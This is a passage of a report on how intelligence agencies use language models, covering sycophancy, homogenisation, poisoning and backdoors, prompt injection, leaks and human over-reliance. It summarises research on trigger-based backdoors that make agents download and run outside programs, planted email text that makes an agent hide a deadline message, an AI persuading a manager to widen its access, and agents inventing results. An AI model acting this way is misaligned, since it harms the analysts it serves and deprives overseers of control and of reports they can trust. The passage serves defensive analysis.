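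Another of their tests is less convincing. The researchers told the models, falsely, that an adopted resolution had failed because of a veto, and asked who had cast it. Three of the four models named Russia most often, and the researchers counted this as bias. But Russia has used its veto often, so naming it could be a sensible guess given the false premise.

### Sycophancy

Swapping countries tests a model's view of the world, but a model's answers can also depend on who is asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what its user appears to believe or want. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates several forms. In regressive sycophancy, a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and in progressive sycophancy it abandons an incorrect one. Opinion sycophancy means repeating the user's views on questions with no agreed answer. Social sycophancy means protecting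 the user's self-image, for example by praising a weak draft.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion. The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert cut accuracy by 16 points. Whether users called themselves experts made almost no difference.

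The result for "we" is a concern for intelligence agencies because they habitually write "we assess". It may be exaggerated, though, because a model could take "What do we think?" as a request to repeat the group's opinion. Analysts can avoid the problem by asking for the model's answer before giving their own.

The newest models still tend to agree with a preference the user has stated. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models, released over about four years, to say yes or no to everyday choices such as a cat's name. Stating a preference first ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement by an average of 24 points, and it did so in 105 of the models. But many recent models agreed less when the user added "right?". Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with a neutral question, and 14 points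 more often when the sentence ended in "maybe?". A test that used only "right?" would make the problem look solved. Analysts are trained to express doubt, so they may often use the tentative wording that draws more agreement.

Challenging a model's answer is also a poor way to find out how sure the model is of it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that before post-training, models seldom dropped an answer when challenged, but every post-trained version did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

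### A paired-prompt test

An agency can measure sycophancy on its own material with a small experiment. Suppose it takes 20 old files, each about whether a military unit was going to leave its base, and gives each file to the model twice, in separate conversations. One prompt begins, "I think the unit will move," and the other, "I think the unit will stay." Both prompts contain the same evidence, since the openings only state an opinion.

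| Model's answer after "will move" | Model's answer after "will stay" | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Move | 6 |
| Stay | Stay | 5 |
| Move | Stay | 8 |
| Stay | Move | 1 |

The model predicted a move in 14 of the 20 files when the analyst expected one, and in seven when the analyst did not. The analyst's stated view therefore shifted the model's answers by 35 percentage points.

Some answers would have changed anyway, as the nuclear benchmark showed, but random changes should go in both directions about equally often. Here, eight of the nine changed answers followed the analyst. If each change were a coin toss, eight or more would follow the analyst only about 2% of the time (10 chances in 512). The agency can be fairly confident that the model is sycophantic on such files, though 20 files are too few to measure precisely how sycophantic it is.

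In those eight files, the model was right only when the analyst was right. Its answer would have looked like a second opinion, but it added nothing to what the analyst already believed.

Testing both views matters because, with only "will move", the agency could not have told whether the model was agreeing with the analyst or tended to predict moves in general. Adding a neutral version, with no opinion, would show whether one view has more influence than the other. Parikh found that the result depends on the wording of the neutral question, so that wording should stay the same across tests.

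The same table works for two languages or two countries. With countries, the agency should write down beforehand which differences ought to matter, such as the size of an army. Otherwise it will be tempted to justify every difference afterwards.

### Homogenisation

A slant that is minor in one draft can become serious when a whole agency uses the same model. Homogenisation means that many analysts receive the same framing and so stop checking one another. Suppose five analysts each have a 20% chance of overlooking the possibility that the brigade is on exercise. If they work independently, all five will overlook it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵). If they all rely on one summary that has a 20% chance of omitting it, all five could overlook it in as many as one case in five.

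Researchers dispute the evidence on how similar models' outputs are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that much of this similarity came from using answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline, since any two answers to the same question will have something in common. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and the paper does not settle whether the "hivemind" is real.

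An agency should make the same correction, because ten drafts about one brigade will resemble each other even if no model was involved. To test the model fairly, the agency could give the same file to two groups of analysts, one with the model and one without, and count the different explanations each group considers.

Using a second model may help. Lee and colleagues found that some models' summaries made judgements more optimistic and others made them more pessimistic. Merging summaries from two models reduced the share of changed judgements on the company filings from 31.5% to 25.6%. The lowest share, 19.5%, came from a procedure that compared the two models' summaries, checked their disagreements against the source and kept the better summary.

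### Arguing from several perspectives

Prompts can easily change a model's answer, which is also useful because analysts can use them to get the contrasting views that BENGAL's topic on bias calls for. An analyst convinced that the brigade is preparing to attack could ask for the strongest case that it is not, or for the view of a neighbouring country's general staff. Directive 203 already requires analysts to assess alternatives, and a model can draft five in a minute.

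*Before the Action* (2026) turns several established analytic techniques into instructions for a model. For devil's advocacy, the model challenges the leading explanation by questioning the reliability and completeness of the evidence and the reasoning. For the analysis of competing hypotheses, it builds a table that marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation, such as the brigade's fuel deliveries, then counts for little.

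There is good evidence, including from Schaeffer and colleagues, that prompts can make outputs more varied, but it is much less certain that the added views are accurate. A review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), reports that models asked to speak for a group often give only its average opinion, and sometimes an outsider's stereotype of it. This is a serious weakness for intelligence work, because a model asked to argue as a foreign general may repeat how American newspapers portray such generals and reinforce the analyst's existing misconceptions.

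The character assigned to a model can also bring sycophancy back. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) links sycophancy in role-playing models to how agreeable the character is, so a devil's advocate should not have a friendly personality.

Measuring perspectives is at an early stage. In *Perspective Dial*, Kim, Mau and Vesey (2025) trained software to place texts by viewpoint, then searched for prompts that would move a model's output towards a chosen viewpoint. The software could distinguish supporters of two Spanish football clubs. But on articles about the 2024 US election, it placed new left-leaning texts closer to the right-leaning examples than to the left-leaning ones. Because it makes this mistake with American politics, it is not ready to map the factions of a closed government.

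None of these results shows that analysts reach better judgements when a model generates counterarguments to their views. An agency could test this on old cases that surprised it. Half of the analysts would receive only the original file, and the other half would also receive the model's alternatives. The agency would then count how many in each group gave serious weight to what actually happened. It would need cases that could not have been in the model's training data.

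## Classifying hostile manipulation and leaks of secrets

An adversary can deliberately cause most of the errors described so far. A summary of the brigade's file might omit the ammunition still in its depot because the model left out a caveat, or because a foreign service had filled the archive with articles about fuel and cancelled leave.

Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to hostile manipulation of their models because they have to read what adversaries write. A bank can block a hostile state's websites and lose little, but an analyst who follows that state's army has to read its newspapers, its officers' posts and its intercepted messages. The people who write these may suspect that an agency will run them through a model. They can get text to the model without breaking into the agency's computers, because the agency collects the material itself.

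The entry point is a good way to sort hostile acts because it usually shows who can defend against them.

| Entry point | What the attacker does | Example | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publishes or alters text that a developer later uses for training | Hundreds of web pages teach a model to behave differently when it meets a certain phrase | Mainly the developer |
| Supply chain | Tampers with a model, dataset or program before the agency receives it | A contractor adapts a model for the agency and hides an unwanted behaviour in it | Purchasing staff and engineers |
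| Retrieved documents | Plants material where the agency's search tool will find it | Ten websites carry the same false story about the brigade | Archive managers and analysts |
| Prompt | Gets hostile text into the request itself | An analyst pastes in an email that contains hidden instructions | Engineers and users |
| Tools | Misuses an agent's access, or corrupts what a tool sends back | A hostile website returns false search results to an agent | Engineers who set permissions |

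The technique and its entry point need separate fields, because the same technique can enter in several ways. Data poisoning means corrupting the material a model is trained on or retrieves from, so it can enter through training data, the supply chain or retrieved documents. Prompt injection is text planted in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction, and it can arrive in a web page, a pasted email or a tool's reply. Catalogues such as NIST's already name these techniques, and an agency can add a field for the entry point.

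### Poison in the training data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model meets a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data to plant one, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

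Gibberish is easy to notice and of limited use to a foreign service. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose that stated a false rule about what to do when a certain company's name appeared in a file path. The rule led the agent to download and run an outsider's program.

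When the poison made up 0.1% of the text, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts. With an unusual string of characters as the trigger, the figure was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models. An agency that tested such a model only on everyday tasks would therefore not detect the poisoning.

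The high success rate required far more poisoned data than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000. But the backdoor still worked some of the time in the largest model when only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned.

An attacker also has to get the text into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this by posting comments on other people's web pages:

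P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, so a state should be able to do it.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are safer. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models, with rates rising from 13.1% for the smallest to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and then gave them clean instruction training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one about ten times larger kept less than 15%. One possible reason for the conflict is that later training seldom affects a rare trigger but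 may weaken a general preference. All of these models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so extending either trend to commercial models is risky.

A foreign service would probably care more about planting false beliefs than gibberish, and false beliefs are harder to filter out. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

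### Tampering in the supply chain

An attacker can also tamper with a model after its original developer has finished with it. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I’m Sorry Dave*, describe a contractor who hides a backdoor in an AI system, and a hostile actor who arranges for an unsuspecting organisation to acquire a compromised one. Puscas, in *Large Language Models and International Security*, notes that some of the people who rank a model's answers during training could falsify the rankings to steer the model. Anyone can also download and alter an open model, and Puscas notes that such changes are very difficult to monitor.

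The record for each model should therefore identify the exact version, every organisation that altered it and the data each one used. It needs updating whenever the model changes. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the first deployment, even though new training data can change a system's outputs. Repeating the original tests would catch a general decline, but Hu and colleagues' results suggest it would miss a backdoor whose trigger was not in the tests.

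### Stories planted for models to find

Poisoning the documents that a model retrieves is easier, because the attacker needs no influence over its training. A retrieval tool passes only the best-matching passages to the model. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) explains that a planted page that resembles the question can displace genuine evidence even if it contains no instructions. If a tool retrieves five passages about the brigade and four repeat one planted story, the model receives at most one genuine report.

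The best-known suspected case of hostile manipulation is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people.

Researchers disagree about how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported the disinformation and 8% cited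 Pravda sites. All 34 answers that cited the sites were responses to narrow questions, mostly about details missing from mainstream coverage. They concluded that the main problem was "data voids", subjects with few good sources, and found little evidence that Russia had manipulated the models.

That is reassuring for ordinary users but much less so for analysts, who regularly ask narrow questions about poorly covered subjects. An adversary can also look for a data void and fill it, so a void does not rule out manipulation. The study used only 13 questions.

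*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a later study of more extreme claims. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights group under American and EU sanctions. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers. In 16.6%, they endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. Some of the models were small or old, and OpenAI said it had retired the one of its models that Demos tested.

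Counting citations alone can exaggerate the risk of manipulation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots. Nearly one in five answers cited Russian state sources, which ISD defined to include official government channels, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Analysts often need those channels, since a Kremlin statement is good evidence of what the Kremlin wants people to believe. An agency should count the answers that use a state source without identifying it as one.

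Some of this material has also reached the archives that developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports that Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. But a page in the archive may never reach a model. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, yet the researchers could not get Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce any of that material. The model did complete, almost word for word, an article by the state broadcaster RT that the archive had saved at least 17 times.

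Comparing the 40,000 pages with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents does not show that Russia has already succeeded, because each of the 250 documents taught the same simple reaction to the same trigger, while the Pravda sites carry many different stories.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Engineers could prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands strictly separate from data. A language model only predicts the next token, so he argues that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely.

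Planted instructions are still rare on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. In tests on 13 models, small models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and less often when the page's structure was kept. An agency that converts web pages to plain text before analysis may therefore make these attacks more likely to succeed.

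Most of the instructions that Google found in a similar search were pranks, advertising or attempts to keep AI systems away. The malicious ones were unsophisticated, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither search provides much evidence about foreign intelligence services. A service that wanted to attack one agency's tool would put its instructions in documents it expected that agency to collect, and would probably avoid the well-known phrases that Google searched for.

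A competition gives a better idea of what skilled people can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and text planted in a marketing email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In intelligence analysis, the equivalent would be an agent leaving a report out of a summary.

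Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for single-exchange attacks, because the attackers could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, but it could also spread an attack over several exchanges, which the competition did not allow.

Newer models resist these attacks better, though some of the protection comes from software around the model. In Anthropic's tests of a browser agent in May 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. An agency that builds its own software around a model should not assume the model comes with those safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test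 by Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an outside benchmark for prompt injection.

These rates are low enough for many businesses, but a foreign service can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). David C therefore recommends limiting what a hijacked model could do. Under one simple rule, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A model reading a foreign newspaper would then lose access to secret reports and be unable to send messages.

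This rule is awkward for analysts, who often want to compare a newspaper story with secret reporting. An agency could have an isolated model extract a date, a place and a unit from the story, then use ordinary software to check their format before passing them on. Hidden instructions would be hard to fit into these three fields, but a false date would easily pass the format check, so the agency would still need to check whether the story is true.

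### Four kinds of leak

Manipulation changes what goes into an assessment, while a leak discloses secret information. Some leaks involve no attacker, so a record of leaks should first describe how the information got out and add the cause later.

| Kind of leak | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to a user without clearance | A tool summarises a secret report for someone cleared only for unclassified material | Whether the tool searches with the user's permissions or its own |
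| Memorised material | A model trained on secret reports recites one of them | Which documents went into training |
| Secret sent to an outside provider | An analyst pastes a secret paragraph into a commercial chatbot to translate it | Where the software sends text and who keeps it |
| Aggregation | A model combines harmless facts and reveals a source | What the facts show together |

Disclosure to an uncleared user often involves a "confused deputy", security specialists' term for a trusted program that acts on behalf of someone with fewer rights. The safest remedy is to have the search software apply the user's permissions before the model receives any documents. Instructing the model not to reveal a secret is a much weaker protection, because a user may find wording that gets around the instruction.

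Document permissions do not protect memorised material, because the model can repeat it without access to the document. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 a company's name, the model returned the phone number and web address from a press release. Those details were public, but a model could memorise the details of a secret source in the same way.

Agents make leaks to outside providers harder to notice. An analyst who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot knows what they sent, but an agent researching the brigade might search the web for an obscure officer's name without the analyst noticing. That query would reveal the agency's interest to whoever runs the search service, and it could be more sensitive than anything the agent finds.

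### Identifying a source from three harmless facts

Aggregation is the hardest leak to classify because no single document contains the secret. Suppose an agency has a source among the 400 people at the brigade's headquarters. Three reports, which many staff may read, each mention one fact about the source:

- The source attended a briefing on 3 May, along with 39 others.
- The source was on leave the following week, when 20 people were away in all.
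- The source can see the fuel records, as can 39 others.

Each fact alone leaves at least 20 candidates. A user then asks a model what the agency knows about its source at the headquarters, and the model puts all three facts in one paragraph. If the facts are independent, the expected number of other people who match all three is:

399 × (40/400) × (20/400) × (40/400) ≈ 0.2

The chance that nobody else matches is about 82% (0.9995³⁹⁹). The brigade's own security officers can look up attendance and leave, so they could probably identify the source if the paragraph reached them. A reader without those records would not learn the source's name from it.

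The facts may not be independent. Senior officers might be more likely both to attend briefings and to see the fuel records, which would leave more candidates. An agency rarely knows such details about a foreign headquarters, so it cannot calculate the danger precisely, but it can still see that each new detail reduces the number of candidates.

IARPA asked for tools that examine a series of questions and estimate the likelihood that the user is seeking a particular secret. It also asked for a way to detect attempts by a model to draw a secret out of its user. A compromised assistant could do this by asking an analyst for a little more "context" each day. An agency that logs only the model's output would have no record of the analyst's replies, which would contain the secret.

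### The remedies BENGAL sought

IARPA's BENGAL programme also looked for ways to remove secrets from models and documents, and to judge unreliable sources. Unlearning would remove a person or document from a trained model without harming its other abilities. IARPA ruled out output filtering, which would leave the secret inside the model.

Some poisoning experiments suggest that it can be hard to make a model forget. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor, but slowly and at varying speeds. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of clean training. An agency therefore cannot assume that a model will forget something just because its later training data is clean. Both teams tested ordinary training, so methods designed for unlearning may still work. It is safer to keep secrets out of training and in a searchable archive, where staff can delete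 documents.

IARPA wanted software that could sanitise documents by verifiably removing both the secret and any side details from which someone could infer it. In the headquarters example, an editor could change "a briefing on 3 May" to "a briefing this spring". If 300 of the 400 staff had attended a spring briefing, the expected number of other matches would rise from 0.2 to 1.5, and the chance that nobody else matched would fall from 82% to about 22%. But the analyst would lose the date, which might show whether the source spoke before or after the brigade received its orders. Verifying the result would require knowing which other reports were circulating and what the adversary already knew.

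BENGAL also sought ways to rate the reliability of sources, and the chatbot studies show why an agency should not leave this to a general-purpose model. Of the 30 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found a Pravda link that did not support the disinformation, only one explicitly flagged the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented it as one of several "conflicting reports". IARPA also wanted to measure corroboration, which requires tracing each story to its origin. If 150 websites copy one article, a tool that counts websites will report 150 sources instead of one.

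Strict controls also weaken analysis when they remove information analysts need. Blocking every Pravda site would keep out false stories, but it would also hide from analysts what Russia wants foreigners to believe.

Even an accurate detector can flag many more legitimate requests than real attacks. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are attempts to extract a secret, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It would flag nine real attempts and about 200 legitimate requests. If every flag blocked an answer, the agency would block about 22 legitimate requests for each attempt it stopped. It could instead send flagged requests to a security officer, who would review urgent ones first. In either case, the agency should record information wrongly withheld as well as information leaked, because counting only leaks would always favor the strictest setting.

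### Treating an AI system as a possible insider

Most of these defences are designed against danger from outside. Martin and Mercer propose treating an AI system as a possible insider. Martin formerly headed the British government's authority on personnel security, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as one who abuses an organisation's trust in ways that could do harm, and argue that an AI system with legitimate access can fit this definition just as a person can.

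They compare human and AI insiders on six main variables:

- Intentionality is how far the harmful act is deliberate. For a model, this can mean a result of its design or instructions, or behaviour that nobody planned.
- External influence is how far an outsider directs the act.
- Covertness is how well the insider conceals it.
- Timing is when the tendency to do harm arose, such as before or after deployment.
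- Access is what the insider can legitimately reach.
- Competence is the skill available for doing harm.

They also adapt the measures organisations use for staff. Before trusting a system, an agency would test it and examine its training data and reputation. It would then restrict and monitor the system's access, investigate warning signs and withdraw the system if necessary. One of their suggestions is to have models from different vendors check one another's outputs.

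Martin and Mercer acknowledge several limits to the comparison. They call the evidence on both human and AI insiders "flimsy". Security staff know little about which early signs to look for in a model. Their examples of AI insiders come mostly from experiments, and the two attribute most of the apparent deceit to the models' instructions and training. An investigator who starts by looking for a motive could easily overlook a badly written prompt.

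"AI insider" also overlaps with the entry points. A model with a backdoor resembles a spy who joined an agency on a foreign service's orders, and a model that obeys planted instructions resembles an employee manipulated by an outsider. An agency that counted "AI insider" as a separate type of attack would record the same incident twice. The six variables work better as extra fields in the record.

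Personnel security categories become more useful once models act as agents. A tool that only summarises can mislead an analyst, but an agent might also query databases, file reports and message other offices. Its harmful actions may look normal in a log because it had permission for each of them. An agent might also be given access to a database for one project and keep it for later ones. Personnel security covers this problem, because employees accumulate access in the same way and managers can review it regularly, while an attack catalogue has no obvious place for it.

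Martin and Mercer also suggest that an AI system might persuade a systems manager to expand its access by claiming that it could not finish its work otherwise. Even if the claim is true, the manager should ask what else the new access would allow, as they would if a colleague made the request.

The comparison with employees does not extend to accountability. An agency can discipline or prosecute a person, but Martin and Mercer write that it is unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system meaningfully accountable. Each agent therefore needs a named officer who approves its access and is responsible for what it does.

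## Classifying errors in how people use the outputs

Two agencies can run the same model on the same reports and send out very different numbers of errors. If the model makes 100 errors a month at each, and reviewers catch 90 at one agency and 40 at the other, the first sends out 10 errors and the second 60. A scheme that classifies only the model's failures would not distinguish the two agencies. It would also miss cases where the model is right and an analyst ignores it.

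BENGAL's subtopics barely cover errors in how people use the outputs, and OWASP gives these errors the same label as the model's own mistakes. An agency therefore has to write most of the categories itself. Five kinds of human error matter most.

| Failure mode | What the person does | Where it appears | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepts a machine's output without enough checking | Processing and analysis, when an analyst reads the output | A correct first judgement that changes to match a wrong output; cited reports that nobody opened |
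| Confirmation bias with a compliant tool | Looks for support for an existing belief, which the model supplies | Analysis, when an analyst words the question | Leading prompts; the same question repeated until the answer changes |
| Skipped review | Leaves out a check that the agency's rules require | Review | Approval within minutes; no comments or edits |
| Loss of skill | Gradually gets worse at doing the work unaided | Every stage, over months or years | Nothing in any single report; falling scores on exercises without the tool |
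| Undisclosed use | Uses a model without telling a reviewer or reader who should know | Drafting and dissemination | Tool logs that show a model's involvement in an unlabelled report; often nothing, if the analyst used a private device |

One bad report can involve several of these errors. An analyst who expects an attack might ask the model, "What shows that the brigade is preparing to attack?" and accept the answer without opening any of the source reports. A supervisor might then approve the draft after a three-minute review. The agency should record all three failures under one incident, because each has a different remedy and preventing any one might have stopped the bad report.

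### Accepting an output too readily

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the machine did not flag. An analyst who copies the false claim that the brigade has left its base makes an error of commission. If the model's summary leaves out the report about ammunition still in the depot and the analyst never looks for it, the analyst makes an error of omission.

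Errors of commission are easier to count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one method, which is to record a person's judgement before showing them the machine's output, then count how often a wrong output overturns a correct judgement. An agency that keeps only final drafts cannot use this method.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare people at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. They switched to follow wrong advice 3.9% of the time in one sample (20 cases) and 9.0% in the other (143 cases). Those rates are fairly low, and following the advice may not always have been careless, because some conditions gave participants no way to work out the right answer. But the experiment did not test errors of omission, which are probably the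 greater danger in intelligence work because a reviewer can at least see and question a wrong sentence.

People also check less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. An analyst who has to log in to a second system to open report 4 will probably open it less often than one who can click on the citation.

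It is less clear how far such results apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Intelligence analysts resemble those experts in knowledge and motivation, though an analyst with 15 minutes before a deadline may behave more like an online worker.

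Two remedies have some experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely on a machine less blindly if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations are less dependable, because they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact passage in report 4 is therefore likely to help an analyst more than a fluent paragraph about why the model relied on the report.

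### Asking for the answer one wants

A model can make confirmation bias easier to indulge. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for British intelligence bodies, point out that an AI tool can return an expected and convenient answer so quickly that the analyst stops looking at other sources. A model trained on past assessments may also repeat them, which will look like agreement to the analyst who wrote them.

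Sycophancy makes this worse, and it can affect a conclusion even when the analysis is sound. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested this with 20 independent runs of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, on a question about immigration and social policy that many human researchers had already analysed with the same data. When the prompt explicitly asked for confirmation, the share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, although its statistical estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly dropped the rule for turning estimates into a verdict.

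A reviewer who checked only the numbers in such a report would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a draft in the brigade example could list the fuel, the cancelled leave and the ammunition accurately, then conclude that an attack is likely because the analyst asked for the case for one. The reviewer needs to see the prompt and ask whether someone with the opposite view would draw the same conclusion from the evidence.

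In the same experiment, agents whose prompt gave them an anti-immigration view without asking them to confirm it changed their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts did not shift. Biased human researchers working on the same data had shifted their estimates. An analyst with a strong opinion may therefore get a fairer calculation from an agent than they would produce themselves, provided they do not tell the agent what to find.

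### Skipped review and loss of skill

Skipped review differs from automation bias because the reviewer may have no particular trust in the machine and may just be short of time. A supervisor who approves a draft with 40 claims in three minutes spends an average of 4.5 seconds on each claim, which is not enough to open a single source. Giving that supervisor fewer drafts to review might help, but more training would not.

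Accurate tools can also make reviewers less attentive. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls verification the stage most critical to reliability and the least explored in the papers it surveyed. Only one of those papers directly measured hallucination in a tool for open-source intelligence, and it reported a rate of 4%. If 4% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, a reviewer who checked a dozen claims would find no errors about 61% of the time (0.96¹²). After a few drafts in which the reviewer finds no errors, checking starts to seem like a waste of effort.

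A reviewer also needs more than the finished text. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), some AI agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results, and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. To verify that the reported numbers were real, the researchers needed the record of what each agent had run. Using a second model as the reviewer does not remove the problem, because models may also rely too much on their tools. *Trusting the Tool* was designed to test this possibility.

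Human reasoning leaves even less of a record. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the most important parts of an analyst's work, such as the alternatives considered and the source biases weighed, are usually left out of the report. It proposes recording them in a searchable, auditable log, which would help investigators find leading questions and unopened sources. But a log filled in by a model may include alternatives that no analyst considered, so each entry should identify who or what wrote it.

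Loss of skill is the slowest of the five failures and the hardest to see. Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, writes in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. An incident log would therefore miss most of them.

Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which people used a language model for knowledge work, and its fluent help left them feeling that they understood a great deal while they learned the least. That research concerns learning something new, and does not show that an analyst with 20 years' experience forgets how to weigh a source. New recruits are probably at greater risk, because they learn the job partly by writing poor drafts and having a senior colleague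 criticize them in detail.

Losing the skill matters because other safeguards depend on it. Hughes and colleagues note that an analyst must know the subject better than the model does to judge whether its output is relevant, which may not always be the case. An agency could check for a loss of skill by having its analysts work through one old file a year without the tool and comparing their scores over time. It would need files of similar difficulty, and a comparison group that seldom uses the tool, to tell whether lower scores reflect a loss of skill or a harder file.

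### Delegating what others have already delegated

Martin's article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence treats the use of AI in analysis as a question of delegation. Policymakers already delegate observation and interpretation to intelligence services to reduce uncertainty and gain an advantage over competitors.

An analyst who gives part of that work to a model delegates it a second time, but this second step can be easier to check. A policymaker cannot question the source behind report 4, whereas an analyst with ten reports on the brigade could read them all and uses the model to save time. The analyst can therefore check at least a sample of the model's output and has little excuse not to. An analyst who uses a model to process a million social media posts is almost in the policymaker's position and has to rely on how well the model did in earlier tests.

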